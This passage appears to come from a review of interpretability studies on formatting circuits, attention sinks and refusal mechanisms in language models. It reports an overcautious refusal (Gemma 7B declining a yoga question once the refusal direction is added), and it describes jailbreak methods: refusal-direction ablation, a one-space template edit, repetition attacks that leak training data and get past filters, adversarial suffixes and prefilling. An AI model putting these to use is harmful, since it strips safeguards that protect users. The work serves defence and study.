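They made a matching change at the previous word to keep the two counts consistent, and repeated the edit in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting or editing the representation of the characters remaining, which has two main dimensions, had similar effects.

These experiments are stronger evidence for a dedicated circuit than the work on split words, because the damage is specific to one kind of prediction and much larger than the damage from a random deletion of equal size. However, they delete directions in the residual stream, not the heads that write to them. They also compare the effect with that on other tokens in wrapped prose, which is a narrower test than comparing it with the effect on other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues looked at where else the heads were active and found that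 some clearly have more than one use.

### A visual illusion for a language model

Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the string @@ instead. Git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, use @@ as a delimiter. The file's own text can start after the second @@ on a line, so it makes sense to start counting there. Gurnee and colleagues then put @@ into the "aluminum" example, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the @@, and the model no longer predicted the next line break as it had before.

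The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions, half of them a repeated character, to see whether any odd pair would have the same effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than mixed ones. A few strings had a much larger effect, mostly ones connected with code or used as delimiters, such as doubled backticks, closing braces and vertical bars. Strings that drew more attention away from the usual target also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

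That link is a correlation. A direct test would insert @@, force the heads back to their normal attention pattern and check whether the line break returns. Still, the researchers predicted the effect from the heads' behaviour on diffs before they tried it, which makes a coincidence less likely. Inserting @@ could also change Haiku's answer when they asked it which of two pieces of text was shorter.

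The illusion shows that someone who understands a formatting circuit can design ordinary-looking text that makes the circuit fail. The damage is only a misplaced line break or a wrong answer about length. This isn't a security breach, because the illusion doesn't make the model comply with a request it would refuse or obey an instruction hidden in a document.

### Do open models count characters too?

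Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's weights, so Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in models anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to estimate the number of characters since the last break, and scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in that number that it explains.

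| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 (four sizes, one probed) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 | 6 |

Pythia-410m predicts line breaks more than three times as often as the largest GPT-2, even though that GPT-2 has several times as many parameters. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data explains the difference, since a model must see enough wrapped text to learn to wrap it.

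The models that do well have a smooth curve like Haiku's, and in both studies individual features respond to particular stretches of the line. The open models differ from Haiku in two main ways. A linear probe on Haiku already reaches an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, while none of the seven open models has its best layer among the first two. The curve also takes up fewer dimensions in the open models. Three dimensions capture at least 94% of the variation in all but GPT-2, while Haiku's curve needs six to reach 95%.

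The experimental set-up may explain part of this. Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width, whereas the Haiku study used widths from 15 to 150. When every line has the same limit, the number of characters so far also determines the number remaining, so probing can't show which of the two a model represents. In the stronger models, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the length of a line. Future work could test whether that period changes with the width of the text.

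A probe's success at reading the count also doesn't guarantee that the model predicts line breaks well. The probe works slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, yet the larger model predicts far more of the breaks. On Gemma-3-4B, the probe's best R² is only 0.49, although models in that family predict 64% to 75% of the breaks. A linear probe may be a poor tool for reading a strongly curved representation. The probe results are also only correlational, so they don't show whether these models use the count as Haiku does.

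Other kinds of layout have had less attention. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent indentation, bracket depth, table position and the size of numbers. They found simple curves when the token itself gives the quantity, and messier representations when the model has to combine information from several positions. Indentation plausibly belongs to the first group, because many vocabularies have single tokens for runs of spaces. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this pattern well, because it combines information from many tokens and still forms a clean curve.

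For indentation, Bassi and Tomar found that heads shift one curve against another 4 to 10 times as strongly in Qwen3-4B as in the Gemma models. Deleting the directions of the curve lowered the accuracy of their probes far more than deleting random directions did. This confirms where the information is, but we can't infer the effect on the model's own output from a drop in probe accuracy.

Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku that respond to a particular row or column of a table. On larger tables, the row and column numbers form curves much like the one for characters.

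### A space in front of the answer

Much of what researchers know about how models handle spaces comes from the models' outputs alone. Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, tested whether it matters if a model has to use the token for a word or number with a leading space or the one without. They studied structured output, in which software blocks every token that doesn't fit a required format, such as a rating from 1 to 5. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how similar "train" and "underground" are, its rating changed depending on whether the permitted tokens had a leading space, even though the five options look the same to a reader.

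Across eight models and 1.28 million answers, tokens with a leading space improved performance by 5% to 10%. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn these tokens better because they see them more often. In a 16-gigabyte sample of text, the tokenizers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen produced tokens with a leading space about 2.5 to 2.7 times as often as their counterparts without one. For Phi, the ratio was only 1.66, and the Phi models were also the only ones that didn't clearly benefit from the space.

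The embeddings fit this explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions of a token have an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.02 for random pairs of tokens, so they are clearly related but far from interchangeable. The average is only slightly higher, at 0.39, in the 70-billion-parameter version.

Another explanation is that the format forces the model away from its chat template. Many templates put a line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a strict format can leave it out. Restoring the line break helped Llama and Gemma more than adding the leading space did, and with the line break in place, the space made no clear difference. Hamilton and Mimno say they haven't shown that the embeddings cause the effect. Under either explanation, the practical advice for anyone who uses a model to label data is to allow white space before the answer.

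### When a tokenizer changes the spacing

Tokenizers also differ in how much of a text's spacing they preserve. Altıntaş and colleagues compared fourteen tokenizers in otherwise identical models. Two of them collapse any run of spaces, tabs and line breaks into a single space, which destroys the indentation of code. GPT-2's tokenizer gives every space its own token. Others have tokens for runs of spaces, either learned from data or fixed in advance, and one works directly on bytes.

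Removing the spaces from English questions reduced the models' accuracy by 17% on average, and putting spaces between the letters of a text reduced it by 64%. The byte-level model's accuracy fell by 69%, even though its tokens for the letters stay the same and the only change is the added spaces. Broken-up tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation. Text spaced out this way is probably rare in training data, so a model may have had little practice at reassembling it.

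Altıntaş and colleagues also argue that trivial differences in white space can be catastrophic in technical notation, but their main example doesn't support this, because accuracy fell when they added dollar signs and braces, not spaces. They asked fourteen models what the unit "cubic metres" measures, writing the unit in several ways. All fourteen were right when it was in plain text, eight when it was between dollar signs in LaTeX, and two when it also had braces. Adding spaces inside the braces left the number at two, and for several tokenizers it didn't even change the tokens.

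Preserving spaces also isn't enough for a model to understand a layout. Only the models with the Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 tokenizers recognized methane from a drawing made of letters and dashes. Two models failed because their tokenizers collapse white space, which ruins such a drawing, but the models with the Gemma 2 and GPT-4o tokenizers also failed, although these tokenizers preserve the spacing. Across all the scientific diagrams, the model with one of the tokenizers that collapse white space did better than average, with a loss of 22% compared with an average of 29%.

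These models were small, with about a billion parameters each. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama version at 300 million and 7 billion parameters. The average loss over all kinds of altered text was 26% for the smallest model and 22% for the largest, so scale helped only a little overall. But the largest model handled typos and similar noise in English much better, with a loss of 9% instead of 20%.

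### Can one space undo a refusal?

A mistake in an unrelated experiment suggested that a single space could make a chat model answer harmful requests that it normally refused. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) had added the space to the end of the chat template of Vicuna, an open chat model, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, they repeated this deliberately with eight open models and 100 harmful requests, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no standard refusal phrase.

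| Model | Counted as harmful, normal template | With one added space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to how rarely a space gets its own token. In a sample of 10,000 web texts, the token after such a space was most often a number. A model that has just read a lone space may therefore start a numbered list, and by writing "1." it has begun to answer. Consistent with this explanation, no model began its answers with a number under the normal template, but several often did after the added space.

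The explanation is probably incomplete. The space changed the likely first tokens especially strongly in Vicuna and MPT, yet it barely affected how often MPT refused, so a shift away from the usual opening words is evidently not enough by itself to change refusal rates. The tokenizer can't be decisive either, because Llama 2 was unaffected and uses the same one as Vicuna and Guanaco. Llama 2 differs in that it begins every answer with a space anyway, so the added space is not unusual for it.

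To test whether such familiarity protects a model, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions. For one copy, they began each training sample with a space. The added-space attack then succeeded on 23% of harmful requests to that copy, compared with 99% for the other. The first copy remained vulnerable to other punctuation marks, so this training protects only against the particular character used.

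Scoring such experiments by looking for refusal phrases is crude, because garbled text contains none and so counts as compliance. In *ASCII Attack* (2026), phrase matching suggested that removing the entire chat template changed Gemma 4 31B's compliance rate by 52.5 percentage points, three to six times the effect that any of the study's judges found. The judges were also unreliable, since guard models rated some of the garbled output as unsafe. Adding a space is a much smaller change, and Lin and colleagues agreed with the automatic label for 74 of the 80 outputs they read, so their results for the space are probably roughly right. Their results for other punctuation marks are less certain, because those marks produced gibberish more often.

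A user of a chat service normally can't carry out this attack, because the service adds the end of the template after the user's message. The space has to come from someone who can edit the template, or from an engineer who leaves it there by accident. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the attack almost never worked on the two from Meta, so the high success rates may not hold for current models. Lin and colleagues compared outputs and next-token probabilities but didn't trace the effect to particular heads or layers, so the circuit behind it is unknown, unlike that of the @@ illusion.

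## Why does repeating one word derail a model?

In July 2023, researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat "poem" forever, it wrote the word several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the model's training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a 9-terabyte collection of web text. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 such passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained memorized details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

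Whether a word worked depended on the tokenizer. Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to diverge, their term for this drift, only with words that are a single token. It either repeated words of several tokens correctly or declined to continue. A user can't easily tell which words qualify. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) point out in *Bye Bye Bye* that in these models' tokenizer, " accomplishment" is one token with its leading space and three without it. Even among single-token words, "company" produced memorized text over 164 times as often as "know".

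### Filters, and what later models did

ChatGPT soon began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*. The written terms did not mention repetition, according to Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*. OpenAI also blocked prompts that contained many copies of one token. Breitenbach and Wood, who work on security at Dropbox, got past this filter by repeating sequences of two tokens. GPT-3.5 then reproduced parts of a software manual, and GPT-4 reproduced a passage from Genesis, so the repeated text does not have to be a single token. They reported the problem on 24 January 2024 and found five days later that OpenAI was blocking those prompts too.

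Such filters screen the prompt but don't change the model. A later version of the original study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025) by Nasr, Rando and colleagues, notes that OpenAI had patched the attack but that divergence remained a general problem. All twelve open models in that study diverged, but they rarely leaked memorized text. LLaMA 65B, for example, produced it in less than 0.14% of cases.

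Google's models also diverged often. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives higher rates for newer models tested with the same number of prompts, about 69% for the 2.0 Flash models and 59% for the 2.5 family. Only about 0.2% of the text these newer models wrote after diverging was memorized, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content. All these models are more than a year old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

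### Somewhere for spare attention to go

The best explanation of divergence involves attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention while contributing little content. An attention head at position i gives each position j up to i a score s, then converts the scores into weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_im) over all positions m up to i)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can see it. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits this explanation to Xiao and colleagues, who first described sinks. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues report that about 99% of heads in Llama 3.2-3B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

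Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything more than absorb spare attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a rival view, in which the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites work suggesting that sinks limit how much information from different tokens gets squeezed together as it passes through the layers. Some newer designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the need for a sink if the spare-attention account is right. But deleting the sinks from an ordinary language model can badly hurt its performance.

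### How the first token becomes a sink

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced how a model creates its sink. They worked mainly with Llama 2-7B, where the process has two stages.

The first attention layer marks the first token. Heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the one at their own position. The first token has nothing before it, so there the heads can only attend to the token itself. Their output at that position contains only that token's content, while at other positions it is normally a mixture of several tokens' content. This difference lets a single neuron in the first MLP block perfectly separate first tokens from the rest.

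In the next layer, two neurons respond to this mark by adding very large values to the residual stream. This greatly increases the norm, or length, of the first token's vector, and heads in later layers then attend to it heavily. Yona and colleagues call these sink neurons, and found them in four models:

| Model | Copies needed to create a false sink | Layer of the sink neurons | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
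| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | third | 1 |
| Llama 2-7B | 1,000 | second | 2 |
| Llama 3-8B (chat) | 4,000 | second | 2 |
| Mistral-7B (chat) | 1,200 | second | 2 |

The second column shows how many times a token must repeat before the model treats the copies like a first token. To check that the sink neurons cause this, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero. The norm fell sharply both at the start of the text and at the repeated tokens, so the same few neurons produce both the true sink and the false ones.

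### Why a long repetition looks like a beginning

Suppose a prompt has some fixed tokens, such as an instruction, followed by n copies of one token. In Theorem 4.1, Yona and colleagues state that as n grows, the model's vector at the last copy approaches the vector it would compute if that token were the entire input. With enough copies, the model can't distinguish the last copy from the same token at the start of a text.

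The reason is dilution. If a head divides its attention evenly, a five-token instruction followed by 95 copies receives 5/100 = 5% of it. With 995 copies, it receives 0.5%. In the first layer, every copy contributes the same value vector v (the content that a head copies from a token), so the head's output at the last copy is

output = (1 − A) v + A p

where A is the instruction's total share of the attention and p is the weighted average of its value vectors. As A approaches 0, the output approaches v, which is exactly what a lone token gets when it attends to itself. Real heads don't divide their attention evenly, but their scores are bounded, so A can't exceed a constant times k/n.

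Rotary position encoding doesn't prevent this, because it changes how much attention each copy gets but not what the copy contributes. The theorem doesn't cover models such as GPT-2, whose learned position vectors give each copy a different value vector.

For deeper layers, the proof relies on each layer being smooth enough to keep a small difference small. It compares only the last position, although later layers also read the earliest copies, where the instruction still has a larger share. The same argument seems able to fill this gap, since the earliest copies are a shrinking part of the sequence. A more important limitation in practice is that the theorem describes a limit and doesn't predict how many copies a given model needs. Some words, including "bit" and "dust", did not create sinks in Llama 2 when Yona and colleagues repeated them.

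Kiya and colleagues tested the same idea by forcing the token at position 16 of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in a Mistral model. They also gave the models 64 copies of one token with nothing before them. In Llama 3.2-3B, very large activations appeared at every position, and adding one different token suppressed them at the positions after it. This fits the dilution account, because 64 tokens are far too few to dilute the effect of even a short prefix. The effect of repetition was weaker and less consistent in Mistral and in a small Pythia model. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that repetition also makes every position resemble a sink in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM.

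A token can also become a sink without being first. When Kiya and colleagues moved Llama 2's start-of-text marker to position 16, 76% of heads still treated it as a sink, and the token now in first place was a sink too. Models evidently respond to the marker itself as well as to the first position.

### A failure without repetition, and a repair

Exact repetition may not be the only cause, so a filter that looks for repeated tokens may not be enough. Yona and colleagues found that in the first layer of Llama 2, one head is often enough to mark a token as first, and different heads do this for different groups of tokens. They inferred that tokens from one group might set off the marking even if no token appears twice.

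Yona and colleagues call this a cluster attack. In one example, two different tokens from the same group had norms of 18.4 and 16.5 after the second layer, far above those of ordinary tokens. The second norm is more informative because any token in first place gets a large norm anyway. The example shows that false sinks don't require repetition. It is unclear whether the attack is a practical threat, because they did not measure how often it makes a model diverge or leak data, and the grouping appeared only in Llama 2.

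The repair changes the activity of a single neuron, the sink neuron. While the model reads the prompt, the patch records this neuron's value at the second token, which normally isn't a sink, and copies it to every later position, including each token the model writes. The true sink at the first token stays intact. In one example, a LLaMA-1 model that had drifted into a company's marketing text kept repeating "company" once patched.

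Yona and colleagues then tested the models with and without the patch on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The average change was −0.3 percentage points for LLaMA-1, +0.2 for Llama 2 and −0.7 for Mistral. The largest single loss was 1.8 points, for LLaMA-1 on a test of truthfulness. They call the changes negligible, which seems fair for the Llama models, but Mistral did slightly worse on all five tests.

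This is the clearest case of interpretability research leading from a formatting circuit to a security fix. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted a failure from a circuit but didn't test a repair. Here the circuit explains an attack that others had already found, predicts a variant and shows where to intervene. The small side effects suggest that the neuron does little else after the first token. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Yona and colleagues report no comparison with patches to randomly chosen neurons and demonstrate the repair with sample outputs instead of divergence rates.

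### From a false sink to leaked text

The circuit explains why the model loses its place, but not why it sometimes continues with memorized text, a question Yona and colleagues leave open. Their main example of a possible leak comes from Pythia-12B, which wrote about 3D printing after 50 copies of "as". The passage paraphrases a web page in the training data, so it would not pass the 50-token test that Nasr and colleagues used.

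In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2-70B 500 prompts that asked it to repeat a token, and it diverged on 78% of them. The model's uncertainty about the next token showed a sustained spike before it produced memorized text. Nonsense and simple repetition usually lacked such a spike. But a spike didn't always lead to memorized text, and Ko and colleagues did not trace it to the sink neurons.

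The number of repetitions is also hard to explain with a single cause. The Pythia prompt and some of Ko and colleagues' prompts contained only 50 copies, while the smaller Llama 2 needed about 1,000 to form a false sink. A model adds copies as it follows the instruction, which may explain part of the difference, and larger models may need fewer. Some divergence may also start before any false sink forms.

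Yona and colleagues traced the circuit only in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The harm they showed was divergence, with some signs of leaked data. They did not test whether a false sink can jailbreak a model, making it comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Breitenbach and Wood came closer to showing a loss of control when they placed 16,000 copies of a word between two questions and GPT-3.5 ignored the first question. Dilution of the early text could explain this, but outsiders can't inspect GPT-3.5's activations to check.

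## Why do refusals depend on the last few tokens of the chat template?

A chat template places a few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. In Llama 3 there are five: a marker that ends the message, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break. They are the same in every conversation, so by themselves they contain no information about the request. But they are the last tokens the model processes before it generates its first word, which often commits it to refusing or complying. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) point out that a chat model that doesn't reason first has no opportunity to deliberate, because its first tokens are already part of the answer.

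Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the only template tokens that can pick up information from a message are those that come after it. Several groups have found that much of the information that determines whether a model refuses passes through these tokens.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for a refusal signal at these tokens in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer and every template position after the instruction, they averaged the residual stream for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

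r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

With 32 layers and five token positions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested each one on other instructions. They considered only directions that caused refusals when added and hardly changed responses to harmless prompts when removed, and kept the one whose removal best prevented refusals. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a refusal, such as "I".

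To remove the direction, they subtracted the residual stream's component along it at every layer and position, the same operation Yang and colleagues used to delete recovered words. In a two-dimensional example, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction scaled to length 1 and x = (2, 1) the residual stream vector. The dot product r̂ · x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 gives the size of x's component along r̂. Subtracting 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) removes that component and leaves the rest of x, (0.8, −0.6), unchanged.

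Without the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests stopped refusing most of them. Adding it at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Editing the model's weights can also make the removal permanent, which cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% without its default system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the conversation), but with only 22.6% when the prompt was included. In the largest model of each family, the edit changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic by at most 1.5 percentage points, but lowered scores on a test of truthfulness by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

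The best direction came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models, and from the marker that ends the user's message in both Llama 3 models. Arditi and colleagues searched only template positions and then removed the direction everywhere, so these results don't yet show that refusals are concentrated on the template.

### Swapping the template's contents

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested the concentration more directly in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama and Mistral families. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, then compared which tokens the attention heads attended to from the final position. On harmful instructions, attention tended to shift from the instruction to the template. One head in the 17th layer of Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless question about green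 tea, but to the template's "assistant" token when the request was harmful.

Since attention alone doesn't show what a model relies on, they also used activation patching. While a model processed a harmful instruction, they replaced the value vectors at only the instruction's tokens or only the template's with those from a harmless instruction. A probe on the last layer then estimated how far the model had moved towards complying.

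Patching the template in a few important heads moved the model much closer to compliance. Patching the instruction had little effect, and in most models it remained far less effective even with many more heads patched. The final position apparently gets most of its information about harm from the template tokens and little directly from the words of the request.

The effect also appeared in the models' answers. When Leong and colleagues patched the template throughout a reply, the models complied with harmful requests at least about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks. The difference was especially large for the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the jailbreaks best.

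These experiments show where the information passes, but the template tokens must first have collected it from the request. The experiments also compare only two regions of the prompt on one task. A model may use the same tokens to collect the topic, the language and everything else it needs for its reply. If so, they are a general bottleneck rather than a circuit dedicated to refusals. Patching the template and measuring the effect on the language of the answer, for example, would help distinguish the two.

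### Recognizing harm and refusing are different things

If someone deletes the template tokens after a harmful request, the model may stop refusing it. This observation led Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, to compare the model's internal vectors at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Both positions can attend to the whole request. The researchers took cases where the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, and checked which group of correctly handled requests the vectors at each position resembled.

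| Request | Closest group at the request's last token | Closest group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

The model's vectors at the end of the request reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the template reflect whether the model will refuse. A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues also report that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

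Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

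The second result is ambiguous on its own, because the refusal direction might simply make the word "No" more likely. The reverse case, a harmful request, is more informative. The normal answer there is "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", in effect calling the request harmless. A direction that represented harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly", so the refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

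The name "refusal direction" therefore slightly overstates what the direction represents. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may be shallow, triggering refusal words without necessarily representing the idea of declining. They added that without the two prescribed answers, the model sometimes declines to help instead of answering the question about harm. Leong and colleagues' "harmfulness" probes at template positions may also partly measure whether the model is about to refuse, because they use much the same difference of averages as the refusal direction.

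Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the harmfulness signal. On prompts that use persuasion to get harmful answers from Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that links the two signals, both in the prompt and in the response, so that a model that recognizes harm is more likely to refuse.

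### How a suffix captures the boundary

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. A search algorithm finds it by trying many token combinations and keeping those that make compliance more likely. The best-known algorithm is GCG, from 2023. The suffix sits right next to the template tokens, and this position is important.

Arditi and colleagues studied one such adversarial suffix in Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last template token, the refusal direction was strong for the unchanged requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to roughly the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix,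 and their contributions shrank. The comparison with random suffixes rules out length as the explanation, but the study covered only one suffix in one small model, so the result may not generalize.

Ben-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this more broadly with many GCG suffixes. They blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the final template tokens, and in other experiments copied activations at those tokens between runs. Both methods indicated that the attack works through this flow of information. They then gave each suffix a dominance score, which measures how much of the information arriving at the template tokens comes from the suffix rather than the rest of the prompt.

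Some suffixes work on only a few requests, while others work on many that weren't used to find them. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance scores, with a correlation of 0.55. Because this correlation is only moderate, a suffix's success must also depend on other things, perhaps including what information it passes to the template tokens. Weakening the suffix's influence on those tokens cut the attack's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, which is good causal evidence that this influence contributes to the attack's success.

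*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* links these attacks to the sinks behind the repeated-word failure. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The sinks make small changes along the refusal direction, which add up over many layers and suppress the refusal signal. These sinks alter the residual stream enough to change the model's answer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that sinks only absorb spare attention.

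Suffix attacks are therefore among the few jailbreaks that researchers have traced to a mechanism inside the model. That mechanism has more to do with the chat template than with how the tokenizer splits words. It doesn't depend on unusual segmentation, which can weaken the refusal signal in other ways.

### When the harmful word appears only in the answer

A model can't refuse at the end of the chat template if it hasn't yet identified the request. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asked the model to combine the first letters of several unrelated words and explain how to make the result. The letters spelled "bomb". Haiku wrote the word, started to give instructions, and then stopped and refused.

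Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that contributed to the word "bomb." Separate paths extracted its letters and promoted them in the output, but the researchers found no sign that the model had put the word together internally before writing it. Unlike the pieces joined in detokenization, the letters came from different words. At the end of the template, little connected the request with bombs.

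Once Haiku had written the word, later positions could attend to it, but the model still finished its sentence before refusing. The start of the next sentence gave it a natural place to refuse. When the researchers kept it from using punctuation, it gave more of the instructions. The example suggests that a model has further chances to refuse after the boundary, but that the pressure to stay grammatical and to continue an answer it has started can delay the refusal. This is a single prompt in one model, so we can't tell from it how common such delays are.

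### Bringing the template back in mid-answer

Attackers can also skip the boundary by writing the beginning of the model's answer themselves, which is called prefilling. This requires an open model or an interface that allows it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several models. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

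They then inserted the template's assistant header again, in the middle of the harmful answer. The model had to start a new reply, and it often refused. Any-Depth Alignment, the defence built on this observation, has two versions. In the first, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, inserts the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. This version needs no training, and it restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95%, even after 500-token prefills.

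The second version inserts the header, reads the model's activations there without generating further text, and passes them to a linear probe trained to recognize harmful answers. For several model families, the probe was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations. A probe on the last token of the answer was consistently worse. Probing the word "assistant" gave some of the best results, while probing an inserted line break was much less useful. These differences support the idea that the header acquired a special role, presumably because training so often paired it with a choice between answering and refusing.

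The harmfulness signal at an inserted header also gets clearer as the answer gets longer. A jailbreak may disguise the request, but after several hundred tokens of harmful text the model has much more evidence of harm. This helps explain why a second header can produce a refusal when the first one didn't.

The next table shows how Gemma 2 9B and several defences handled harmful requests with a 500-token prefill. The last column shows how often they blocked or refused safe prompts that look harmful.

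| Defence | Harmful answers refused or blocked | Safe prompts refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Training the model to refuse in mid-answer | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 1.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100% for the probe under the same attack, with almost no false alarms on ordinary benchmarks. They also report that the average success rate of adversarial prompts falls from over 50% to below 3%. But the numbers for different defences aren't quite comparable, because the undefended model has to write a recognizable refusal phrase, while a probe or guard model only has to flag the text.

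Leong and colleagues had proposed a related defence that doesn't insert tokens. They took a probe from the template positions, applied it to each token of the answer, and added a harmfulness direction whenever the probe's output exceeded a threshold. This cut the success rate of one jailbreak from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma 2 9B, and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama 3 8B. Their probe worked fairly well on ordinary answer tokens, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is hard to detect from such tokens. But Leong and colleagues looked at the first 50 tokens and compared successful jailbreaks with answers to plainly harmless instructions, while Zhang and colleagues used more varied conversations and looked much further into the answers.

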